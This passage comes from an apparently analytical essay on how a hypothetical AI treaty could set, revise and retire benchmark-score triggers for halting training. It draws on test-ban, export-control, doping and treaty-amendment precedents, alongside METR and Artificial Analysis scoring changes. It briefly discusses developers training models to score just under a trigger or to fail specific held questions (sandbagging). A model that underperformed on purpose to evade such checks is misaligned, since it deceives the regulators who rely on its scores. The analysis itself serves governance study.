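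A new protocol, signed in June 1990, allowed on-site inspection of tests above 35 kilotons and direct measurement of those above 50. By then, American analysts had revised their seismic methods and lowered their estimates of the yields of past Soviet tests. According to Evernden and Marsh, the government only started to accept the proper correction in 1987, ten years after its scientists had conceded the need for one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) dates the treaty's ratification to 11 December 1990. That was more than sixteen years after the signing, and the limit was still 150 kilotons.

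Protocol P could have the same fault as the Nevada formula. If American testers developed its harness on American models, a Chinese model might score lower because the tools or message format suited it badly. Inspectors from both countries could follow the protocol perfectly and still get a misleading result. The parties could check for this by running the protocol on openly available models from several countries, and the test-ban case suggests they shouldn't wait for ratification to do so.

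But a bomb has one true yield, so the two governments were arguing about a quantity that a better instrument could measure more accurately, and agreement between two methods was good evidence that both were right. The number of tasks a model can solve depends on its tools, budget and number of attempts, so there is no single true score to measure.

Cheating on a limit on bomb yield is also harder than cheating on a capability test. A state can't set off ten bombs in private and submit the one with the lowest reading, as a developer might with versions of a model. The Senate committee considered a scheme to muffle a 300-kiloton explosion in a huge cavity, which would have taken years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Training a model to do badly on one test would probably cost much less.

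### Speed limits for exported computers

A computer's rated speed is easier to establish than a bomb's yield, because anyone with the specifications can calculate it. But export limits based on speed quickly went out of date. The United States requires a licence to sell fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, because the machines have military as well as civilian uses. It also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that agrees by consensus on lists of sensitive goods, which each member applies through its own law.

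Until 2006 the unit was MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. For a single processor, the rating was

speed × (1/3 + word length / 96)

where the word length is the number of bits the processor handles at once. A 64-bit calculation therefore counted in full and a 32-bit one counted two-thirds. In a machine whose processors shared memory, the first counted in full and each of the others at 75%. A machine with 32 processors rated at 4,000 each would have a total rating of 4,000 × (1 + 31 × 0.75), or 97,000 MTOPS. Nobody had to switch the machine on.

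In 1998, exporters needed a licence to sell computers faster than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to military buyers in the most tightly controlled group of countries that could still buy such machines. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed. In 1999, Apple made a television advertisement showing tanks surrounding its new desktop, because the machine was fast enough to fall under the export rules.

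Presidents kept raising the limit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described a July 1999 plan to allow faster machines (GAO 1999). It later reported that the limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, effective immediately. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), President George W. Bush announced an increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, bringing the total rise to 95-fold in less than four years.

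The Bush administration argued that if American firms didn't sell such machines, others would. IT World Canada's *GAO* reports that the administration expected computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors to flood the market in early 2002. It also pointed out that buyers can connect small computers into a powerful one. Under the limit of August 2000, for instance, someone who couldn't buy a machine rated at 100,000 MTOPS could have bought four rated at 25,000 without a licence and linked them, though the combination might have been less efficient.

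GAO doubted that the increases had a sound basis. Its *Export Controls*, testimony about a September 1998 report, disputed a Stanford University study that had been a key element in an earlier decision to relax the controls. American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in the countries concerned, and GAO found no sign that those countries could freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere.

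In 2002 GAO concluded that the latest increases in the computer control threshold "were not adequately justified". The National Defense Authorization Act of 1998 required the president to explain what military uses the newly permitted machines could have and how these would affect national security. GAO was still finding gaps in these explanations in 2006, as it reported in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold*.

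GAO's criticism matters for AI because it separates two reasons for raising a limit, that controls no longer work and that the technology isn't dangerous. A computer on sale everywhere may be pointless to control but still dangerous. Similarly, once freely downloadable models solved 50% of the tasks in Test T, companies would call the threshold obsolete. They might be right that a halt no longer achieved much, but the models would be as useful to an attacker as before. A treaty could require a published assessment of the danger before any increase, but the American experience suggests that governments may raise the number anyway and do the assessment badly.

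By the mid-2000s the unit, MTOPS, was out of date. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* reports that the computer industry complained MTOPS no longer reflected the technology, and that the Wassenaar Arrangement had adopted a measure in teraflops, or trillions of floating-point operations per second. The United States switched in 2006. The new rating, in weighted teraflops, is a machine's speed on 64-bit calculations multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, or by 0.3 for other processors.

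A vector machine that performs one trillion such calculations per second has a rating of 0.9, while a non-vector machine of the same speed has a rating of 0.3. The first American limit in the new unit was 0.75, so only the vector machine would have needed a licence. No single factor could convert the old limit into the new one, because the old formula did not weight machines by type. Governments replacing Test T would have a similar problem even if both tests were excellent, since a new test may change which models count as advanced.

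Wassenaar members agreed to raise the new number too, in December 2009. The American president then had to report to Congress, and did so on 7 February 2011, fourteen months later, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. Even after every member had agreed to it, the international number took longer to reach American rules than a national limit had in 2000, when a president changed it with immediate effect.

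One Nvidia A100, the chip in the earlier example of counting training computation, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The old formula would count each of these as half an operation, but one chip would still perform about 800 times the 2002 limit.

Like these speed limits, a compute threshold for AI training would be something anyone could calculate, but it would quickly become outdated. A score trigger would also become outdated quickly, and nobody can calculate a model's score from its design. The workaround with small computers has a closer parallel, since a developer could keep several specialised models under the threshold and sell software that combines them. Protocol P would have to specify whether inspectors test the individual models or the combination.

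### The testosterone ratio

The body produces testosterone naturally, so anti-doping officials compare its level in an athlete's urine with that of epitestosterone, a closely related substance whose level doesn't rise when someone takes testosterone. The normal ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone is about 1. In 1982 the International Olympic Committee (IOC) made a ratio above 6 its criterion for doping, as *Geneticizing Ethnicity and Diet* recounts. Laboratories separate the two substances and measure each with a mass spectrometer. The German Sport University Cologne's *Testosterone* shows a negative sample with a ratio of 1.65 and a positive one with 14.5.

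Most of the trouble came from natural differences between people. *Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs Do Not Influence the Urinary Testosterone/Epitestosterone Glucuronide Ratio* explains that Asian individuals excreted only small amounts of testosterone in the form that the test measures, so a doped athlete could still pass. The reason is partly genetic. *Impact of UGT2B17 gene deletion on the steroid profile of an athlete* explains that some people lack the main enzyme that converts testosterone into that form.

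If an athlete with a natural T/E ratio of 0.3 takes testosterone and the ratio rises tenfold, it reaches only 3. Another athlete might have a ratio of 5 without taking anything, so no single limit would classify both correctly. The sample can also be misleading, since Molaioni, Abate and colleagues found in *Urine stability, steroid profile and T/E ratio* that decay in storage is often associated with a higher ratio.

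The limit stayed at 6 for more than twenty years. Anti-Doping Research (2015) explains that the IOC handed responsibility for the list of prohibited substances to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 2004. That year, WADA decided to lower the limit to 4, starting in 2005, to catch more doped athletes with naturally low ratios. But a lower limit also flags more athletes who have not doped.

WADA could accept this because laboratories had a second test. Synthetic testosterone usually contains a slightly different proportion of carbon-13 to carbon-12 than the body's own, and an isotope test can detect the difference. *Reporting and managing elevated testosterone/epitestosterone ratios* (Mareck, Geyer and colleagues, 2011) gives the Cologne laboratory's results for 2005 to 2009. Of 63,510 samples, 1,442 had a ratio above 4, and the isotope test was positive for 80 of these, about one in 18.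 The test may have missed some doped athletes, but an automatic ban at 4 would presumably have punished many innocent people. Lowering the limit from 6 to 4 didn't significantly change the number of positive findings.

*From Population- to Subject-Based Limits of T/E Ratio to Detect Testosterone Abuse* (Sottas, Saudan and colleagues, 2008) studied limits based on each athlete's own history instead of one limit for everyone. Under such limits, a jump in the ratio from 0.3 to 1.5 would look suspicious, even though 1.5 is far below the general limit of 4. WADA has moved in this direction, and since 2016 its database has recorded steroid profiles from the laboratories.

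A laboratory could also measure the ratio correctly and still miss doping. In the early 2000s, the California company BALCO supplied leading athletes with drugs, including a testosterone product designed to keep the ratio normal. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. The scheme came to light after a coach sent anti-doping officials a syringe containing another BALCO product in 2003, and federal agents searched the company that September. The sprinter Marion Jones admitted in 2007 that she had used one of BALCO's steroids and gave up the five medals she had won at the Sydney Olympics.

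An AI treaty would need similar help from insiders, because a model trained to score 49% on Test T could have a valid score. It would also need a second test, which is harder to copy from sport. The isotope test works because it detects a different physical sign of the same act, and inspectors have no equivalent that directly shows whether a model is dangerous. They could follow a high score with red-teaming or a trial with human novices, but these take longer and require the judgment that a score trigger is supposed to avoid. Still, a treaty could let the 50% result trigger an inspection at once and make the halt depend on what the inspectors find.

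Limits based on past results are less useful for AI models than for athletes. An athlete's natural ratio stays fairly constant, so a sudden change is suspicious, but developers expect each new model to do better than the last. Disputed tests would be easier to repeat for AI, because a saved copy of a model's weights doesn't decay as a stored urine sample does. Another team could run the test again years later on exactly the same model.

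The way governments adopt WADA's changes may be the most useful part of the doping system. WADA is a private foundation and can't bind states, so the UNESCO International Convention against Doping in Sport, adopted in October 2005, attaches WADA's prohibited list as an annex. Under Article 34, WADA informs UNESCO's Director-General when it changes the list, and the Director-General sends the change to every party as a proposed amendment. The parties have 45 days to object. The amendment is approved unless two-thirds of them object, and it takes effect 45 days after the Director-General announces the approval.

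With roughly 190 parties, about 127 would have to object to stop a change. A new list can therefore become binding in little more than three months without any government voting for it. The reduction of the ratio from 6 to 4 came too early for this procedure, but later versions of the list have used it.

The secretariat of an AI treaty could replace Test T every year in the same way, which might be fast enough to keep ahead of saturation. However, a party to the UNESCO convention can declare in advance that it doesn't accept an amendment and remain bound by the old annex. This does little harm in sport, where few governments have much to lose from a change to the list. But a government would have a strong reason to keep the old version of Test T if the new one would stop its country's leading company from training its next model. Rival governments would then have to decide whether to accept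 a stricter limit than that country's.

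## Who decides once the number is fixed

Somebody would still have to write each new version of Test T, even if every government accepted it. The example clause fixes one number, 50%, and leaves at least eight decisions to other people.

| Decision | What someone has to settle | Who would probably settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Which 200 tasks make up Test T | A few specialists hired by the secretariat |
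| Version | Whether correcting a faulty task changes past results | The test's makers, unless the treaty requires approval |
| Harness | Which tools, memory and prompts the model gets | The secretariat's engineers, with advice from the developer |
| Budget | How many tokens and attempts each task allows | The secretariat, within what its funders will pay for |
| Cheating | Whether a stolen answer is a success, a failure or neither | Reviewers who read the transcripts |
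| Margin | How far the trigger lies below the danger line | The council, because someone has to bear the cost of an error |
| Retirement | When Test T has stopped distinguishing between models | Statisticians first, then perhaps the council |
| Linking | Which score on a new test equals 50% on the old one | Statisticians |

Ministers would probably see only the margin as theirs to decide. The other decisions resemble those evaluators already make for each new model. METR's staff test harnesses on a small development set of tasks, choose one, and then run the model six times on each task in a larger set. They also check whether the model had enough tokens. Software and staff flag runs that look like cheating, and several reviewers decide how to re-score them.

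These are ordinary working decisions. Near a legal threshold, though, almost any of them could reverse the outcome.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and a 12-hour trigger

On 20 February 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart of time horizons. AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* puts the estimate at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. If a treaty had halted training at a horizon of 12 hours, Anthropic would have had to stop.

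On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, lowering its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, so Anthropic could have resumed. METR's mistake would have been the only cause of the 11-day halt.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the mistake. For each model, METR looks for the horizon h and the slope β that make the recorded passes and fails most likely. Until March, its software also subtracted a penalty for steep slopes, so it was maximising

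10 × (log-likelihood of the results) − β²

The penalty made every curve a little too flat. Opus 4.6 succeeds at most of the tasks in the suite, and when a strong model's curve is too flat, it falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the estimated horizon too long. For weak models, the estimate was too short. METR has since replaced the 10 with 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

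Fixing a mistake would be uncontroversial, but METR also analysed the data in several other ways and got very different results for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Result under a 12-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|
| With the mistaken penalty | About 14 h 30 min | Training stops |
| Penalty removed | 11 h 59 min | Training continues |
| Same slope for every model | About 8 h 20 min | Training continues |
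| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min | Training continues |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | Training continues |

With a trigger of 10 hours, the March correction would have changed nothing, but any of the last three choices would have let Anthropic carry on. The common slope is a serious candidate because it did best in METR's test of how well each method predicted results it hadn't used. The 8 h 20 min figure is worked back from METR's noise-adjusted figure. The case for private tasks is that developers are less likely to have trained on them. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks either, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation, but a rival government might still insist on leaving the public tasks out.

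METR isn't very concerned about these differences because reasonable choices generally stay within the very wide confidence intervals. That is a good answer for research, but a treaty with a 10-hour threshold would have to use one value from the table, so whoever chose the method would determine the result.

In one experiment, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded every time at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and removing them makes it drop more steeply. If the trigger were a 10-hour ceiling, a developer could get back under it by making its model more reliable on easy tasks. The parties could prevent this by choosing a different curve, but someone would also have to make that decision.

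### An index that changed under GPT-6 Astra

The company Artificial Analysis tests AI models and combines several benchmarks into one score, its Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 when OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison reports. It was level with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Six days later, after two updates, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put the model's score at 53.

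A hypothetical treaty clause that halts training at a score of 55 would have halted Astra's training at launch, then lifted the halt within a week. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* listed the model at 57 in early November, apparently on yet another version of the index, so the halt would have resumed.

The company had good reasons for these changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test, GPQA Diamond, because the best models had saturated it, and doubled the weight of private tests to 40% to make the index harder for developers to game. In the next update, it added harder command-line tasks and replaced a banking test with a broader test of office work. Scores often drop when a benchmark's makers revise it so that better models have room to score higher. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports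 that an earlier revision lowered the best scores from 73 to 50 or below.

A treaty could try to convert the old limit into the new units, but the September scores show why linking would have failed here.

| Model | Score at Astra's launch | Score after the two updates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |

Astra and Sol both scored 61 before the updates. Afterward, one scored 53 and the other 47, and no formula based only on the old score could produce both results. If statisticians had converted an old limit of 61 into a new one of 50, the two models' legal status would have diverged from one week to the next.

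Artificial Analysis also chose when to update the index. It says it "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable while companies were releasing major models. It then changed the index the day after Astra came out. The timing hardly matters to a customer comparing products, but under the 55-point clause, OpenAI would have avoided the first halt if Artificial Analysis had made both updates a week earlier.

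Some of the choices are much smaller. Version 5 of the index includes AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, which rates models against each other on an Elo scale like the one for chess players. To fit it into the index, Artificial Analysis calculates

(Elo − 500) / 2000

and gives the result a weight of 15%. A rating of 1,600 becomes 0.55 and adds 8.25 points to the index. The company may change these parameters as models improve. If it divided by 2,500 instead, the same rating would add 6.6 points, and a model at 56 would fall below 55. Few ministers would notice a change in that divisor.

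Artificial Analysis uses AI models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to mark the work in AA-Briefcase, and divides the marking among them to reduce bias. In August, the company upgraded the models that mark several of its tests, and scores rose slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A treaty's secretariat would have to decide whether one company's model may mark the work of a rival's model, and what to do when a marking model becomes obsolete.

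### Who had seen FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. At about the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. A forum post in January 2025 complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. Its contract had kept it from naming the sponsor until around o3's launch. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and the main protection was a verbal agreement not to train on them.

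Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But the released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. A trigger at 20% would have stopped o3 based on OpenAI's test but not on Epoch's.

OpenAI wanted a high score. Under a ceiling trigger, a sponsor that held the questions could do more harm by training its model to fail those specific questions. A verbal promise would be a weak safeguard between rival states.

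### Whether discretion only moves

A critic of score triggers could conclude that fixing the number only moves discretion to people whom the public can't see. Researchers who study criminal sentencing call this idea the hydraulic thesis. From around 1980, some American states limited judges' freedom to choose a sentence. Critics predicted that the power would move to prosecutors, who choose the charge, as water pushed down in one place rises in another.

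The evidence is mixed. Terance Miethe compared Minnesota cases from before and after the state introduced sentencing guidelines, and in 1987 reported little change in how prosecutors charged and bargained. David Bjerk studied "three strikes" laws, which impose very long sentences for a third serious crime. He found in 2005 that prosecutors became more likely to reduce a charge to a minor offence when conviction on the original charge would have brought such a sentence. The two findings are compatible, since prosecutors presumably had less reason to work around moderate guidelines than around a sentence they thought far too harsh. A treaty clause that halts a training run worth billions of dollars is closer to the three-strikes laws than to the Minnesota guidelines.

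Defenders of score triggers can reply that it matters when and how people use discretion. An engineer who decides that stolen answers count as failures is setting a general rule before anyone has run the test. If the rule is public, governments can object to it on its merits. A council voting on whether to halt one company's model knows which company a halt would hurt, and so do the people lobbying the council.

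The parties could also agree that changes apply only to later models. The September updates would then not have changed Astra's status, but the rule would also have kept Opus 4.6 under a halt because of a mistake METR had already admitted. The parties could make an exception for corrections, though someone would then have to decide what counts as one. Removing the penalty is clearly a correction. Switching to a common slope because it predicts better might be a correction or a new method, and Anthropic and its rivals would probably disagree about which.

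These replies would be stronger if there were hundreds of developers. A legislator who sets a speed limit does not know which drivers will break it. But after the September updates, Artificial Analysis listed six leading models within six points of each other: Fable 5.1 and Astra at 53, Claude Opus 5 at 51, Claude Fable 5 at 50, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 48 and Sol at 47. A committee choosing between a threshold of 52 and one of 49 would be deciding whether to include two more of Anthropic's models.

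Wording a proposal in general terms would also do little to hide which company it affects. Fable 5.1 did better than Astra on AA-Briefcase, and Astra did better on the command-line tasks. Under a ceiling trigger, giving office projects more weight would therefore bring Anthropic closer to the limit, whatever the stated reasons.

Delaying a change helps somewhat. If it applies only to models whose training begins a year later, nobody can be sure which company will be ahead by then. However, FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted only 14 months, so a test first used after a year's delay might have two useful months left.

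Testers can also reach opposite results without any rivalry between states. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026) reports that researchers at Fudan University found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a red line on self-replication. The Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. Both testers are Chinese, as is Alibaba.

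A company can also rewrite a threshold after its model crosses it. Anthropic had promised stronger precautions for a model that could "significantly help" certain groups to make chemical or biological weapons. Bello recounts that in April 2026 the company acknowledged that a new model met this wording "under a very literal reading", but thought the model did not pose the level of risk the wording was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May. Anthropic may have been right about the risk, but a treaty that let the regulated party rewrite a threshold a month after crossing it would not restrain anyone.

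The hydraulic thesis looks about half right for a score trigger. Discretion moves, but people find it harder to target a particular model when they have to use that discretion early and publicly. How much harder depends on who holds the discretion and who can stop them.

### Six ways to divide the authority

| Procedure | Speed | Who can block a change | Exposure to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty amendment | Years | Enough states to prevent ratification | Low for the experts, but governments that gain from delay have great power |
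| Council vote | Weeks or months | One state if there is a veto, otherwise a large minority | High for states with leading companies, which can trade votes and favours |
| Automatic adoption unless states object | Three months to two years | A set share of the parties | Moderate, mostly through whoever drafts the proposal |
| Technical committee | Days or weeks | A majority of its members | High, because few people have the skills and many have worked for developers |
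| Outside tester | Days | Nobody, unless the treaty provides for it | High, through funding and access to models |
| Screening number, then committee judgment | Immediate for the screening, months or years for the decision | The committee, and then the parties | Moderate, because a company must influence more than one body |

Requiring a treaty amendment is the safest way to protect the 50% threshold from a temporary majority, but it is the worst way to fix a faulty test task because amendments can take decades. In 1999, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved an amendment to enlarge its governing board, and in 2025 it still hadn't received enough acceptances to take effect.

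A council can decide quickly if no single state has a veto. The parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer can tighten its schedules by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change binds all parties, even those that voted against it, six months after they receive notice. The Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals requires consensus to list a chemical, and since 2006 a few governments have repeatedly kept chrysotile asbestos off the list against the advice of the convention's expert committee. MIRI's draft treaty would be closer to Rotterdam because it gives each council member a veto, so a member whose company was about to cross the threshold could block a decision alone.

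Under automatic adoption, the opponents of a change have to organise, rather than its supporters. UNESCO's members adopt WADA's list of banned substances this way. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea adds a safeguard for the states most affected. Most technical amendments take effect unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. An AI treaty could use computing power instead of tonnage. This might persuade the leading states to join, but if the United States alone held half of the computing power, it could block amendments by itself.

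The European Union already gives its executive a similar power over AI. Article 51(3) of the AI Act directs the Commission to amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when technical progress makes this necessary. The European Parliament and the Council of member states then have three months to object, which either can extend by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to stop the change, and the Council needs a qualified majority. The Commission could therefore lower the number without new legislation even if a sizeable minority of governments opposed it. It can also rely on courts that its member states obey, support that a treaty secretariat would lack in a dispute with the United States or China.

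A technical committee could have dealt with METR's mistake quickly, but governments would find it harder to accept the committee's judgment about the margin. Finke considers a council of experts that would decide when to relax limits on AI. He points out that the signatories might weigh the risks differently from the experts, for instance by caring more about unemployment than about AI systems escaping control, or might be more or less cautious overall. He expects governments to see such a council as a limit on their sovereignty, which would make them less likely to join.

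Outside testers such as METR and Epoch already have the staff and experience, but they depend on developers for access to unreleased models and sometimes for money. Credit ratings show the risk of writing a private score into law. From 1975, American regulators tied some of their rules to the grades of recognised credit-rating agencies, which bond issuers were paying. After many highly rated mortgage securities collapsed in 2007 and 2008, Congress told regulators to remove ratings from their rules. A treaty could avoid the worst of this conflict of interest by funding the tester from the parties' dues and forbidding payments from developers.

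The Stockholm Convention on long-lived toxic chemicals uses numbers only to begin a review. Under its Annex D, a chemical counts as persistent if, for example, it takes more than two months for half of it to break down in water. It counts as accumulating in living things if its concentration in aquatic species is more than 5,000 times that in the water. A committee of 31 government-appointed experts applies these criteria and may also accept other evidence. If a chemical passes, the committee studies its risks and then the costs of controlling it. The treaty's parties decide whether to list it, by a three-quarters vote if they can't reach consensus.

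The freedom to consider other evidence proved useful with the industrial chemical PFOS, which didn't reach the figure of 5,000 in fish because it binds to proteins instead of collecting in fat. A strict numerical rule would have excluded it, but the committee let it through because it builds up in predators such as polar bears. Even so, the parties didn't list PFOS until 2009, four years after Sweden proposed it.

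In an AI treaty, a score of 50% on Test T could trigger an immediate but temporary halt to training, and a committee could have 60 days to confirm or lift it. The committee would still decide the outcome, but training would stop while it deliberated. Some governments already seem to want a version of this. According to Bello, signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a Finnish-Norwegian call for an institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

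No single procedure suits all eight decisions in the example clause. A technical committee that publishes its reasons should repair broken tasks and bugs in the harness. Changes to the tasks, the budget and the treatment of cheating could be adopted automatically once a year, with time for objections. The margin is a choice about who bears a risk, so governments should vote on it. Linking is harder to assign because it can move the legal line further than most amendments would, even though it looks like a statistical task.

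### When a test expires

The rules for retiring a test also need to cover what happens if nobody can agree on a successor. Someone first has to declare that the test has expired, and even a minor announcement can have a large effect. If the trigger had been set at 24 hours, governments would have learned from METR's May 2026 warning about measurements above 16 hours that nobody could reliably establish whether a model had reached it.

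If the duty lapses when the test expires, a government that wants to free its companies from it gains by blocking every replacement. It can credibly justify this by pointing to faults in the new tasks, which usually have some. If the duty persists, a government that wants to restrain its rivals has the same incentive, because Test T would by then trigger the duty for nearly every new model and freeze much of the industry.

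The default matters even when both sides are willing to compromise. In the late 1970s, the political scientists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal studied school budgets in Oregon, where officials proposed a budget and the law set the default a district received if voters rejected it. The worse the default was for voters, the larger the budget officials could get them to accept.

The same reasoning applies to a replacement for Test T. Suppose State A, home to a leading company, wants the line on the new Test U at 70%, and State B wants it at 30%. Both must agree, and each prefers whichever outcome is closer to the line it wants. If the duty lapses, having no line is equivalent to a line at 100%. If the duty persists, the old limit on Test T is roughly as strict as a line at 5% on Test U.

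| If they can't agree | Line if State A makes the proposal | Line if State B makes the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The duty lapses | 70% | 40% |
| The duty persists | 55% | 30% |

If the duty lapses by default, State B would accept a threshold as high as 70%, because that is closer to its preferred 30% than having no threshold. State A won't go below 40%, which is as far from its preferred threshold as having none. If the duty persists by default, State A would accept almost anything to escape the freeze, and State B is the one in a position to refuse. Changing the default moves the agreed threshold by 10 or 15 percentage points, whoever writes the proposal.

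The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows how carefully diplomats can design a default. The United Nations lifted its sanctions, but under the Security Council's resolution they would return if a participant complained of serious violations and the Council didn't vote within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member's veto, which can normally prevent sanctions, would therefore restore them. Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint in August 2025, the Council failed to adopt a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and they returned in September, although Russia and China disputed the legality of this.

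If a treaty doesn't mention expiry, the duty would probably persist after the AI test becomes saturated. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, generally lets a state escape a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties hadn't foreseen the change, and any competent drafter would foresee saturation. A government that disliked this would have to withdraw from the treaty or break it.

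That possibility limits what states that favour restriction can gain. A freeze becomes more expensive each month, since developers can't train even modest new products. Finke assumes that governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and a state with a leading company might eventually decide that its reputation was worth less than the next model. If it left the treaty, its rivals would have no limit.

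Finke warns that developers who expect a time limit to lapse could use the remaining months to prepare for faster development. A company could order chips, collect data and have a large training run ready to start when the limit expires. He also expects the date to attract lobbying, because everyone who wants to influence the governments would know when to try. Some people may also lobby to keep restrictions after development has become safe.

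When a saturated test has no agreed successor, the developer's own staff may end up deciding whether a model has the capability in question. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines how Anthropic assessed whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. They may know the model better than anyone else, but they work for the company whose plans depend on the answer, and a foreign government would have no reason to accept their judgment.

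Drafters could choose a fallback that neither side likes much, so that both have a reason to finish the new test. For example, if Test T expires without a successor, a compute threshold could apply for up to a year. States that favour restriction would worry that more efficient training methods could make the threshold less effective, while states with leading companies would dislike a cap on their largest training runs. The parties would have to choose the threshold carefully, because a loose one would have much the same effect as a lapse, and a strict one much the same effect as a freeze.

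The parties could also adopt Test U on the same day as Test T and keep it in reserve. It would take over automatically once, say, three developers' models had passed 80% on Test T, so nobody could block the switch at the last minute. But on the day of signing, no model would score well enough on Test U for statisticians to estimate which score matches 50% on Test T. The parties would have to agree on a method for setting the new threshold, such as running a few reference models on both tests, and accept the result before they knew whose next model it would stop.
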